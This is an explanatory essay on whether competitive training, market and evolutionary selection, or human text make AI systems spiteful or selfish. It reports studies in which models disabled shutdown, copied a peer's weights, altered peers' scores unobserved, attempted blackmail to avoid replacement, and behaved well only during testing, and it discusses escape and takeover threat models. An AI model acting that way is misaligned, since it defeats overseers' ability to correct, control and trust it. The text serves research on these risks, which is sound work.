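An agent that shoots a rival and takes its apples may have worked out that shooting brings more apples, may have a habit of firing at anything that looks like a rival, or may value the rival's loss for its own sake. Competitive training rewards the shot in all three cases, so researchers can't tell which explanation is right from the agent's behaviour during training.

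Researchers could test whether an agent harms others for gain, from habit or out of spite by making harm unprofitable. They would take an agent that had learned in competition and give it a new task, in which harming another agent lowered its own score and could bring no later benefit. An agent that had harmed others only for gain would stop once it understood the new rules. One acting from habit might keep firing its beam, but wouldn't think of doing harm in other ways, such as locking a door or deleting a file. A spiteful agent would use any means it had, provided the penalty was small enough. Researchers could measure how strong its preference was by varying the penalty.

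A convincing experiment would need a comparison agent trained on the same tasks with absolute scoring, because a language model might have picked up hostility from human text before the competition began. It should also let agents help others at the same sacrifice to themselves as harming them, as Watson and colleagues did in their experiment on people.

No published experiment appears to have run this whole test. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, asks whether agents rewarded for relative performance are more prone to conflict than agents rewarded for absolute performance, and whether any such difference lasts through later training or carries over to unfamiliar tasks. It describes these questions as largely unanswered. The answers matter because narrow training can have wide effects. For example, *Persona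 Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that rewarding wrong answers made models misbehave much more broadly.

Several experiments partly address whether training AI agents against one another produces spite. Hughes and colleagues gave their agents an envious motive, which led the agents to destroy apples for no gain. *neuralFOMO* (2025) had eight language models play a game of allocating points. In one reported exchange, Qwen-3-30B gave up four points to lower its opponent's score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 chose the same fair option on every turn. All eight models had already been trained before they played, so the sacrifice can't be traced to competitive training and could as easily come from training on human text.

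Some evidence also suggests that attitudes trained in one game carry over to others. Tennant and colleagues trained a language model to follow moral principles in one game and found that it applied them in similar games, according to *MoralReason* (2025), which adds that the games may have been too alike to prove much. If a model can carry fairness from one game to the next, it might also carry rivalry, but the same doubt about similar games would apply.

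### Four routes to a spiteful machine

The fullest account of how training might produce spite is the 2023 report by Macé and colleagues for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict involving AI. It describes four routes:

- *Commitment.* Training may favour a spiteful preference because other agents notice it and back down, as in Chicken.
- *A shortcut to reward.* Where the best strategy is to harm others, as in a tournament that keeps only the top scorer, wanting to harm them leads straight to a high score.
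- *Imitation.* If the people an AI learns from often retaliate when it does them no good, the AI may infer that retaliation is worth having for its own sake.
- *Faulty generalization.* A motive that did little harm in training may lead to much worse behaviour in new situations.

Harsh punishment is an example of the last route. Suppose agents in training deter all cheating by threatening endless retaliation. Because no agent cheats, the threat is never carried out, and neither training nor natural selection can correct a threat that is never tested. If another system cheats by mistake years later, the retaliation begins. A taste for punishing cheats may also be simpler to learn than working out when punishment is worthwhile, much as anger can replace calculation in animals. Macé and colleagues note that people have extended retribution as far as eternal torment for sinners, which nobody could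 have predicted from the evolutionary pressures alone.

They also consider spite towards particular groups. Training could encourage it if agents belonged to teams that fought over scarce resources, or if developers selected whole teams based on how well they did against other teams.

Spite worries them for two reasons. A spiteful system might cause suffering because it values suffering, and it has less reason to settle a conflict because it counts the other side's losses as partial compensation for its own. They concentrate on preferences because a capable system will tend to protect what it wants, while it may drop a tactic. An AI without spite would probably do less damage even if developers failed to give it the goals they intended.

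### Making training less competitive

Macé and colleagues suggest several changes to training. Developers could select agents by absolute scores, give them some reward for benefiting others, and search for situations that provoke spiteful behaviour so that training can discourage it. They could replace zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills, and drop games like Chicken that reward a reputation for spite. When an AI learns from human demonstrations, developers could filter spiteful examples out of the data and instruct the demonstrators on how to handle conflicts.

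Absolute scoring would remove only part of the incentive for harm. The agents in DeepMind's apple-gathering game already had absolute scores, and they shot each other because apples were scarce. When there are enough apples for everyone, agents with absolute scores have no reason to shoot, but agents scored against each other still do.

Giving up zero-sum games could mean losing the reasoning gains that *SPIRAL* found they produce. The proposal depends on whether other games would improve reasoning as much. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to an opponent that keeps improving, and self-play in a game where both sides can win would also provide such a partner. Liu and colleagues suggest cooperative games as a next step but didn't try them. Macé and colleagues make an exception for safety methods that need opponents, such as debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides so that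 a judge can spot mistakes.

Hammond and colleagues add that the order of tasks may matter. An agent can't learn complicated cooperation until it has mastered simpler kinds, so they propose starting with easy cooperative tasks and making them harder. They would also test agents with a wide variety of partners, including malicious ones, and in situations that tempt an agent to betray others when nobody seems to be watching. Competition can teach unwanted skills as well as unwanted motives. Hammond and colleagues cite an experiment in which an agent learned to manipulate others through a shared communication channel.

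It is harder to remove spite without also removing useful firmness. An AI that negotiates for people may sometimes need to punish cheating, and an observer can't always tell whether it did so to deter the cheater or to make them suffer. Macé and colleagues think researchers first need to develop better tests for telling these motives apart.

Rivals might also offer worse deals to a less spiteful AI, though Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small. They add that their proposals would matter most if developers failed to give an AI the goals they intended, and that people would have little reason to mind such an AI getting a bad deal. On balance, they think reducing spite is moderately more likely to help than to hurt.

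### Whether early motives last

These changes are worthwhile only if they affect the finished system's preferences. Macé and colleagues are not confident that the changes would do so, and consider two possibilities.

The order of training may matter a great deal. Early on, a system might acquire rough motives, such as a motive to harm others in certain circumstances, and some of these might develop into a lasting goal. If the system then came to understand its own training, it might behave well only to keep training from changing that goal. Developers could prevent this by making early training less competitive, but they would have to predict which motives a kind of training produces and what those motives develop into. Macé and colleagues think no one can yet make either prediction with any confidence.

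Alternatively, training may lead to much the same result whatever order it happens in. A few months of early competition would then have no lasting effect, and only the rewards over the whole process would matter. Less competitive rewards could still help, provided that the system adopts the goal they are meant to instill and doesn't just act as if it had.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) provides some evidence that the order of training matters. Brown and Young trained agents to find an object of a given colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. They then trained most of the agents in a second stage with a different object. To test the agents, they put each of 108 into mazes with pairs of objects, many of them unfamiliar, and recorded which object it went to.

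The agents' choices were fairly consistent. In about 90% of pairs, a single score for each object predicted which one an agent would choose more often. Attractions from the first stage lasted through the second, even when the two stages' objects shared neither colour nor shape. When the objects shared a feature, agents became more attached to that feature and learned less about what was new. Reversing the order of the stages could therefore change what an agent ended up pursuing.

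Brown and Young could also predict many of these preferences from an agent's training history, using a model with only a few variables. Macé and colleagues say developers would need this kind of prediction. However, a preference for crosses is much simpler than a wish to harm.

These were small networks in mazes with no other agents, so the result may not hold for a large language model. But real training can resemble the experiment's second stage, where the first object was absent and agents lost nothing by staying attracted to it. A model that became spiteful in competitive games and then trained on mathematics would have nobody to harm, so its spite would never lower its score. Later training would directly discourage the spite only if it gave the model chances to hurt others and penalized it for taking them.

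## Competition and copying among AI systems

Training changes one set of parameters at a time. Afterwards, people copy the model onto thousands of machines, adapt some of the copies and abandon models that disappoint them. This process is closer to natural selection than gradient descent is, because many variants exist at once and people copy some more than others.

### Hendrycks's argument

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that this process will favour AIs that harm people. His argument has four premises:

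1. AI systems will meet the conditions for natural selection.
2. Natural selection usually favours selfish behaviour.
3. The mechanisms that make some animals cooperate won't make AIs cooperate with people.
4. Competition will stop people from reliably weeding out selfish AIs.

He concludes that the most influential AIs will be selfish, and that people will lose control once these AIs are more capable than humans.

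The first premise is easy to accept. Companies, armies and private users want different things from an agent, so agents will vary. Developers reuse the designs, data and code of successful systems, so new systems inherit traits from earlier ones. Some systems will spread faster than others because they are useful or only seem useful, or because their owners depend on them and hesitate to switch them off.

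Hendrycks adds that AI generations can be very short. A trait with a 10% advantage per generation, like aggression in the earlier example, spreads from 1% to 50% of a population in about 48 generations. That takes 48 years if people replace their agents annually, but about seven weeks if they replace them daily.

In the second premise, "selfish" means spreading one's own information at the expense of others, with or without intent. Hendrycks says that an AI that automates a job and leaves someone unemployed is often selfish in this sense. This standard is very broad, and a spreadsheet that replaces a worker might meet it. In his more worrying example, one agent is told never to break the law and another is told not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it will sometimes earn more, and companies may copy it for that reason.

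For the third premise, he reviews the usual explanations of cooperation. An AI gains from returning favours only while people have something to offer it. Kin selection would lead AIs to favour one another, since they have far more in common with each other than with people.

Much of the argument depends on the fourth premise. Hendrycks accepts that developers will try to select for good behaviour, but he expects careful developers to fall behind careless ones. Human raters also reward answers they believe are right, even if those answers are wrong.

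### The domestication reply

Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. The three conditions in his first premise also hold when a breeder chooses which dogs mate. His second premise is true mainly of blind selection, where nobody chooses. Hendrycks set the distinction aside because it matters little to biological theory, but Boudry and Friederich think it matters a great deal for predicting which traits will spread.

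A population can be called domesticated if people control its reproduction. Many dog breeds have become meek and obedient, partly because people usually kill dogs that attack someone, or at least keep them from breeding. AI systems are domesticated in this sense too. People decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw, and they mostly want systems that are helpful and obedient.

Boudry and Friederich also doubt that competition must make products more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers avoid airlines they don't trust and regulators enforce standards. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed poor security and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

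They concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has so many uses and engineers understand so little of how it works. Another difference is that a plane crash kills the airline's own customers, who therefore have a strong reason to demand safety. An AI agent that breaks the law without getting caught may benefit its owner while hurting somebody else, in which case the owner has a reason to keep it.

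### Foxes and fighting dogs

The best-known experiment in breeding animals for docility began in Siberia in 1959. The geneticist Dmitry Belyaev, and later his colleague Lyudmila Trut, bred fur-farm foxes, most of which feared people or tried to bite them. A tester offered each pup food while trying to stroke it, every month from the age of one month to about six months. The testers then sorted the foxes into those that fled or bit, those that tolerated handling, and those that wagged their tails and whined for attention.

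Only about 5% of the males and 20% of the females became parents. The team did not train the foxes and limited their time with people, so that any change would come mainly from inheritance. After six generations, some pups were so eager for human company that the team added an "elite" class for them. In 1999, Trut reported that elite foxes had made up 18% of the tenth generation and 35% of the twentieth, and now made up 70% to 80%.

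This supports the domestication reply. Strict, consistent selection made a fearful animal friendly within a few decades, even though the breeders knew nothing about the genes involved. The foxes had a head start, though, since historical research has traced their ancestors to Canadian fur farms, where people had already been breeding them for decades.

The researchers also bred a separate line from the most aggressive foxes, and its descendants became more hostile to people. Boudry and Friederich point out that breeders likewise selected fighting dogs such as pit bulls and rottweilers for aggression, at least towards other animals. An army could select AI systems for lethality. Those systems would be domesticated but not safe, so the reply is reassuring only if the people doing the selecting aim for safety.

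Unlike a fox, a capable AI might also work out what the test is for, and could then behave well only during testing. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system would do this only if it already had selfish aims to hide, so deception can't explain where those aims came from. They are right that deception doesn't explain how selection would produce selfish aims. But if a harmful aim came from another source, such as a badly chosen reward, selection on test results might fail to remove it.

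### Selection by a market

The fox breeders measured the trait they wanted, whereas buyers of AI often measure something else, such as price. The breeders also got changes they had not selected for, including floppy ears and white patches, because some traits tend to change together.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) showed that the same can happen with AI agents. Each market had 20 agents that did arithmetic with five-digit numbers. All of them ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their written instructions. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, the program replaced it with a new agent that had a reworded version of the instructions from one of the five most profitable agents.

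In one market, agents lost 500 units for a wrong answer. In the other, they paid no penalty for mistakes but paid 1 unit for every token, or piece of a word, they wrote. The table shows averages over ten runs of 25 rounds each.

| Market | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for mistakes | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
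| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

In the market that charged for tokens, an agent that wrote 309 tokens per answer lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth round, while one that wrote 160 lasted until the seventeenth. Agents that showed their working got more answers right but wrote more, so they disappeared first. Surviving instructions included "You are a silent calculator." In eight of the ten runs, every agent left at the end descended from a single founder.

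No agent knew the rules or received any feedback, so none cut corners on purpose. Selection alone produced agents that were cheap and nearly useless. It couldn't have produced hostility, because the agents had no way to affect one another. A buyer who checked the answers would have stopped the decline, as the fines did in the other market, so the result is most relevant to work that buyers can't easily check.

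The outcome of selection also depends on the language model. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes in which agents played a donation game for ten generations, with only the top half surviving each generation. Cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and decreased among those built on GPT-4o, so this form of relative scoring didn't make every population less generous.

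### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in the journal PNAS. They distinguish *breeder* scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from *ecosystem* scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes. They expect ecosystems to produce cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even among very simple programs.

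Around 1990, the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer in which small programs copy themselves, with occasional errors, and compete for memory and processing time. The first program was 80 instructions long. Parasites of about 45 instructions soon appeared that had lost the code for copying and used their neighbours' code instead. Other programs then evolved that captured the parasites' processing time, though Ray had specified neither behaviour.

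The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) is a set of coding agents that improve themselves. The system picks an agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version of it, and tests that version on programming tasks. Müller and colleagues think such methods are getting closer to an ecosystem. In his essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry disagrees. People chose the programming tests, and an agent's results largely determine whether the system uses it to produce new versions.

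Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that regulators check five properties to judge whether a system can evolve. They don't apply the list to these two cases, but doing so is easy.

| Property | Tierra | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Creating new instances | Programs copy themselves | The system creates new versions |
| Passing on changes | In the program's code | In the agent's code |
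| Source of variation | Random errors | Rewriting by a language model |
| What selects | Scarce memory and processing time | Programming tests that people chose |
| Access to the outside world | None | Coding tools in a closed environment |

The fourth row distinguishes a breeder from an ecosystem, which the list alone doesn't do because both can evolve. A program that wrote worse code but copied itself faster would spread in Tierra, while in the Darwin Gödel Machine it would fail the tests.

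The two sides also disagree about borrowing between AI systems. Boudry and Friederich think natural selection has less effect when developers take ideas from each other's systems, because this mixes lines of descent. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, Müller and colleagues see a danger in borrowing because an AI might find and add whatever code it needed to survive, much as bacteria become resistant to antibiotics by picking up genes from unrelated bacteria. Borrowing can also spread a harmful trait much faster than descent alone.

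### Can breeders keep control?

Müller and colleagues consider livestock a misleading comparison for AI. Breeding a cow for milk doesn't make her harder to fence in, they argue, but people select AI for intelligence, and people can control animals because they are more intelligent. Boudry replies that chess programs have long been stronger than any grandmaster and are no harder to control than they used to be.

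A coding agent that is good at finding flaws in software could use the same skill to get around restrictions, whereas chess skill is of no use outside chess. Selecting for general ability therefore makes a system harder to control if it resists. A restriction that blocks the system's task could give it a reason to resist, though ability alone doesn't.

Boudry's commentary appeared in July 2026 alongside *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026), which argues that breeders can test only how an AI behaves and so can easily miss rare but catastrophic failures. If a model did something disastrous once in 100,000 tasks, a trial of 10,000 tasks would have a 90% chance of missing the flaw. If the model then handled a million tasks a day, it would fail about ten times daily.

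In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that breeders chose dogs by their behaviour for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. But *The Selfish Machine* itself notes that breeding sometimes reactivated dormant genes and made potatoes poisonous. Growers could discover this in one field before planting the variety widely, whereas a company can release a flawed model to millions of people at once.

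They also disagree about how many breeders there are. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose parameters are public. Müller and colleagues say the process looks more like ecology than animal breeding, because users, hobbyists and competitors all affect which versions spread. A company may select for docility, but a platform that uses its model may select versions that hold people's attention, and a criminal may select versions that evade filters.

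Boudry compares this to medieval farming, where thousands of people bred crops and dogs without any central plan. Many of their choices were unconscious, but people still did the selecting. Because they wanted different things, they produced many kinds of dog. He thinks a variety of breeders makes it less likely that all AIs will become selfish. If some breeders select for addictive or criminal AI, he blames their intentions, as he would blame a tobacco company for its cigarettes.

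Variety among AI systems is less reassuring if a single dangerous kind can do great harm. Breeders with different aims may also favour the same trait. For example, a spammer, a propagandist and a thief would all prefer an agent that gets past filters. Boudry's distinction identifies who is responsible, but people can deliberately breed harmful AI without any blind selection.

The two sides disagree less in practice than their exchange suggests. According to a release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute, Müller and colleagues want complete, centralized human control over AI reproduction. Boudry distrusts their appeal to precaution, because banning a technology also means giving up its benefits, but he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

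### If some systems escape

Language models have already copied themselves in tests, sometimes by exploiting security flaws in other machines. Müller and colleagues say such copying would allow uncontrolled evolution to begin, though it isn't yet a result of evolution. Boudry thinks AIs will probably reproduce without supervision at some point, through accident or malice.

Getting rid of AI programs that copy themselves could be difficult. Müller and colleagues compare imperfect containment to antibiotics, which kill the susceptible bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. Suppose a million copies of a program have escaped, and 100 of them are good at hiding. Each clean-up deletes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of those good at hiding, and the survivors then multiply back to a million. The share of copies that are good at hiding rises to about 0.5% after the first clean-up,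 20% after the second and 93% after the third.

Boudry accepts this but expects a long arms race rather than a catastrophe. Some computer viruses change their own code to escape detection, and defenders have kept up with them for decades. He adds that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and that docile AIs could help hunt escaped ones. A reader commented on Boudry's essay that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because they descend from animals that people bred. Escaped AIs might likewise keep some of their trained behavior.

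But a parasite that kills all its hosts dies with them, and a program needs computers and electricity more directly than it needs people. For now people supply both, so a program that killed everyone would lose that supply. Boudry acknowledges that humans drove several large animals to extinction. He attributes this to our much greater intelligence, but expects escaped AIs to face well-behaved AIs of similar ability.

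*The Selfish Machine* raises the possibility that intelligent AIs would plan their own evolution. Harris (2026) models such a process in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, replacing random mutation with deliberate design. Selection would still operate under planning. If some AIs designed descendants that copied themselves quickly and others didn't, the fast copiers would become more common, whatever the other designers had intended.

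### Would uncontrolled selection produce spite?

The debate is almost entirely about selfishness. In Tierra, a program that captures a parasite's processing time does selfish harm, because it uses that time to make more copies of itself. Cheating and manipulation are also selfish harm when they help a program make more copies of itself. Spite can evolve only under the conditions in Hamilton's rule, and copies of an AI model could meet some of them better than any animal does.

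Suppose a data centre has room for 100 programs, and 50 of them are copies of one model. One copy can crash three unrelated programs, but only by crashing itself too. If it does, the remaining programs fill the four empty places in proportion to their numbers. Copies of the model fill about two of those places, so their total rises from 50 to about 51. The copy that crashed gains nothing, much like a bacterium that bursts to release its toxin.

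The table shows how this depends on the model's share and on who can fill the empty places. In the last row, 10,000 programs compete for the empty places, and the model has no copies outside the data centre.

| Copies among the 100 programs | Who competes for the four places | Places the copies win | Net result for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Programs in the data centre | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| 50 | Programs in the data centre | 2.0 | +1.0 |
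| 90 | Programs in the data centre | 3.7 | +2.7 |
| 50 | All 10,000 programs | 0.02 | −0.98 |

The threshold is the same as for marker genes. A model with a 10% share increases that share only if each copy that crashes itself also crashes more than nine outsiders. Spite would therefore be most likely to spread where a model was already common and competition was local.

Copies would also have to recognize one another, since crashing programs at random would harm copies as well as outsiders. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) discusses greenbeard genes in connection with cooperation among similar programs. Software could use a secret key as the identifying mark. A program could then cheat by carrying the key but leaving the sacrifices to others. Exact copying would rarely produce such a cheat by accident, but people often modify models, and a modification could produce one.

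Two features of real computing make spite less likely. When a program crashes, its owner usually restarts it, so a saboteur doesn't free a place for its own kind. Software can also often damage other software without damaging itself. A copy that crashed three rivals and survived would do better than one that crashed along with them, and its behaviour would be selfish rather than spiteful.

A third feature is that people usually copy a model from a stored file, not from a running program, which makes the label "spite" harder to apply. Like a sterile worker insect, a running copy has no offspring to lose. If it shuts itself down to help the stored model spread, the act is spiteful or selfish depending on whether the actor is the running copy or the whole set of copies. The same question arises for bacterial clones. For preventing sabotage, it matters more that the prospect of being shut down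 could not deter such a copy.

Spite towards people would be harder to select for, because people don't take up places that a program could fill. An AI lineage might gain from harming people if that freed electricity or removed someone who was deleting its copies. If the copy that did the harm also gained, its behaviour would be the selfishness Hendrycks describes.

Researchers have studied how kin selection produces altruism in software. In *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (2024), simulated agents evolved to feed their kin. The only special ability the researchers gave them was telling adults, infants and their own offspring apart. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models selection on AI lineages but assumes that copies act independently, which rules out the coordinated behaviour that matters most here.

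### Do models favour their own kind?

Today's language models have not been through generations of uncontrolled selection, so if they favour copies of themselves, the cause is probably their training or the text they learned from. Selection could still act on this favouritism later.

*The AI in the Mirror* (2025) had models play a public goods game for 20 rounds. Some were told they were playing "another AI agent" and others that they were playing themselves. This changed contributions for five or six of the nine pairs of instructions tested, but in the first study the difference was never more than 4 points. Most models instructed to think of the group gave less when told they were playing themselves, while most with selfish instructions gave more. In a second study, with reworded instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 gave more when told it was playing itself, whichever instructions it had. Because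 the models were told who they were playing, the game didn't test whether they could recognize a copy unaided.

In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) observed five models in seven settings where they could help or harm other models. Two, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, showed more concern for models of their own family than for others. Opus 4.8 also helped more when helping took less away from its own task and when the other model expressed more distress. Cassel and colleagues stress that they measured apparent concern, which could have other causes.

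Other research found models protecting one another from people. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026), all the models tested, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes acted to protect another model by introducing deliberate errors, disabling shutdown procedures or copying the other model's parameters elsewhere. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes a task in which a model graded its peers and altered their scores when it thought nobody was watching. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune the instructions never mentioned protecting peers, and that the models learned of their relationship with those peers from documents they read during the task.

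Duke University's *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (2026) suggests that training against causing harm may have generalized too broadly, leading models to treat deleting another AI as a harm to avoid. This explanation does not require loyalty to kin. Spite also requires discriminating against outsiders, and a model that protected every AI equally would not treat any AIs as outsiders to attack.

AI agents have both cooperated and fought with each other while carrying out tasks. The research organization METR has documented agents giving up their own chance of completing a task to benefit their group, according to i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026). Machine's *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (2026) describes an experiment in which several agents shared a computer system. Each was told to translate the same program into a different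 programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Within four hours of noticing each other, they were fighting, and they shut down each other's processes.

Only one translation could replace the original, so stopping a rival helped an agent finish its own task. The agents in that fight used harm as a means to an end, which didn't require selection for hostility. In METR's cases, agents accepted a loss to help others, while in the fight they harmed others for their own gain. No agent in either case accepted a loss to harm an outsider so that its copies would benefit, and none of these studies gave a model that choice.

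## Hostility learned from human text

A language model can write a convincing threat without having evolved from ancestors that gained by making threats, as humans did. It learns from human text, which includes a great deal about quarrels, betrayals and feuds. The model picks up these patterns the same way it learns grammar, through training that reduces its errors on that text.

### How prediction teaches revenge

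Suppose that in the training text, characters who have just been betrayed take revenge in the next sentence 30% of the time, other characters do so 2% of the time, and the two situations are equally common. A network that ignored the betrayal would do best by always giving revenge a probability of 16%, with an average error of about 0.44. A network that told the two situations apart could lower its error to about 0.35. Gradient descent therefore pushes the network to detect betrayals and to make revenge more likely after them.

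Predicting real text requires much finer distinctions, since a patient character takes revenge differently from a hot-tempered one. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, note that a frustrated customer phrases a reply differently from a satisfied one. A network that represents the writer's mood in some form can therefore predict the next word better.

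Later training teaches the network to write as one particular character, a helpful assistant. Developers can't specify what the assistant should do in every situation, so the network handles the rest using what it learned about people and fictional characters. If later training doesn't cover how an assistant responds to being replaced, the network may respond as a frightened employee would.

In *The Resource Frame*, Drexler calls learning from human text "the mimicry channel" and distinguishes it from the pressures that shape the model itself. Companies select models for usefulness, but the text used to train them still reflects its authors' biological ancestry. A model can therefore act as though it wanted power or survival when the context brings out patterns learned from that text. Drexler thinks these patterns are easier to change than an animal's drives because the rest of the system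 isn't organized around them.

### Continuing a story

Boudry attributes the apparent deception, blackmail and malice of today's models largely to their ability to continue a narrative. He cites the AI safety researcher Séb Krier, who observed that a model placed in a scenario about a rogue AI will produce text that fits it. The same model will declare its love if placed in a romance novel.

This plausibly explains many alarming test results, since a prompt that gives a model a secret about the person who is about to shut it down reads like the opening of a thriller. But an experiment in 2025 showed that a model can be hostile even when nothing in the prompt suggests a hostile story, so the prompt isn't always the whole explanation.

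### From bad code to hostility

Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw. The fine-tuned model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia's Japanese-language summary of the study. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original model. When asked for philosophical thoughts, it sometimes replied that AI should enslave humanity.

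The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*, where "misaligned" means behaving against the developers' intentions. They had picked questions that might bring out such answers, so the 20% does not measure how often they would occur in everyday use. Some questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, invite a villainous answer, while others were as ordinary as a user saying "hey I feel bored".

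OpenAI's researchers repeated the experiment with controls in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They trained separate copies of GPT-4o on correct and incorrect answers in code and eight kinds of advice, including health, law and car maintenance. Training on incorrect answers in any of these fields made the model broadly misaligned, but training on correct answers did not, so fine-tuning alone wasn't the cause. After training on bad car advice, one model suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. The effect was just as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so it can't simply be safety training wearing off.

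Training a model to write flawed code can lead it to talk of enslaving people. Betley's team suggested that training a model to behave badly in one task reinforces bad behaviour in general, according to Nature Asia's English summary. Owain Evans, a member of the team, gave a more specific explanation in an interview with Qureshi (2026) for the 80,000 Hours podcast. He said that an assistant that is treacherous when writing Python but good in everything else would have a very strange personality, and that human text contains hardly anyone like that but plenty of characters who are malicious in general.

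Suppose text contains 100 generally malicious characters for each one who is malicious only when programming. If both kinds would write the same insecure code, examples of it are no evidence for one over the other, so the generally malicious kind remains 100 times more likely. Evans says this isn't a full explanation, since networks can also learn very narrow habits.

Another experiment by his group supports the idea. The researchers fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless facts about a person, such as a favourite soup and composer, all of which were true of Adolf Hitler. The model began to give its name as Hitler and express his political views. The training examples contained no politics or bad behaviour to reinforce, so the model must have combined the facts with what it had already learned about Hitler.

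### Villains inside the network

As a network processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The OpenAI researchers used a second network to break GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million simpler patterns, called features. They looked for features that became more active after harmful fine-tuning and tested the effects of strengthening or weakening them.

The feature with the most influence on misalignment, which the researchers named the "toxic persona", responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and weakening it in the misaligned models removed much of the bad behaviour. Several of the other influential features related to sarcasm and satire.

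*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified patterns of this kind in a model before any harmful fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning can't have created them. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of these patterns. They first reproduced emergent misalignment in four smaller models, which gave misaligned answers to 17–35% of test questions. Strengthening a single feature in one model that had not had harmful training raised its rate of misaligned answers to 62%.

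They then searched a million web pages for those that activated these features most. Many described villains, domination or coercive control, while others shared only a mocking tone. Fine-tuning models on these pages mostly made the models incoherent and did not reliably make them malicious. Questions and answers that another AI wrote using the same pages as a starting point were better at making the models malicious. In the largest of the four models, they led to misaligned answers 10.4% of the time, compared with 4.0% when the other AI started from randomly chosen pages.

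Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may link the assistant role to a character the model already has, rather than teach it a new one. A page about a villain would not create that link, because it doesn't present the villain as the assistant. The evidence for where the features came from is weaker, because the models' training data is secret and the team had to search a similar public collection instead.

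Other researchers have complicated this account. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misalignment is broad but uneven, and that the model's activations before fine-tuning help predict which questions will get the worst answers. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers whether harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep different characters apart. If so, some of the bad answers would come from the model mixing up characters rather than consistently playing a malicious one.

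### A dial for evil

In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic published a simpler way to find such traits, which they called *persona vectors*. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, adapted it to models that are still in training. They had a model continue prompts about an evil character and prompts about a harmless one, kept the continuations that fitted, and averaged the activations for each group. The persona vector is the difference:

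v = average for evil − average for harmless

If activations consisted of only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for evil and (1, 1) for harmless, the vector would be the difference, (2, 0). Adding a multiple of it while the model writes makes the answers more evil, and subtracting it makes them less so. A model with the vector added might advise someone who finds a neighbour's wallet to keep the cash and return the wallet. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, comparing the vector with a model's activations at the end of a prompt also predicts how strongly the trait will appear in the answer.

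Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors from copies of the model OLMo-3 saved at different points in its training. They could already find one for evil after 0.22% of pre-training. Adding this early vector to the finished chat model still made its answers more evil. Later training reduced the trait but did not remove the underlying pattern. Most of the reduction came at a stage where developers show the model pairs of answers and reward it for favouring the better one.

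### Desperation, anger and blackmail

Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic applied a similar method to emotions in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 emotion words, including "spiteful", "vengeful" and "vindictive", and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each. They then computed one vector per emotion from the activations on these stories.

They then tested whether the vectors affect harmful behaviour. In one scenario, an AI assistant learns from company emails that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. The team used an earlier version of the model because the finished one too often recognized the scenario as a test and didn't attempt blackmail.

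| Change to the activations | Share of runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| More "desperate" | 72% |
| Less "calm" | 66% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% |
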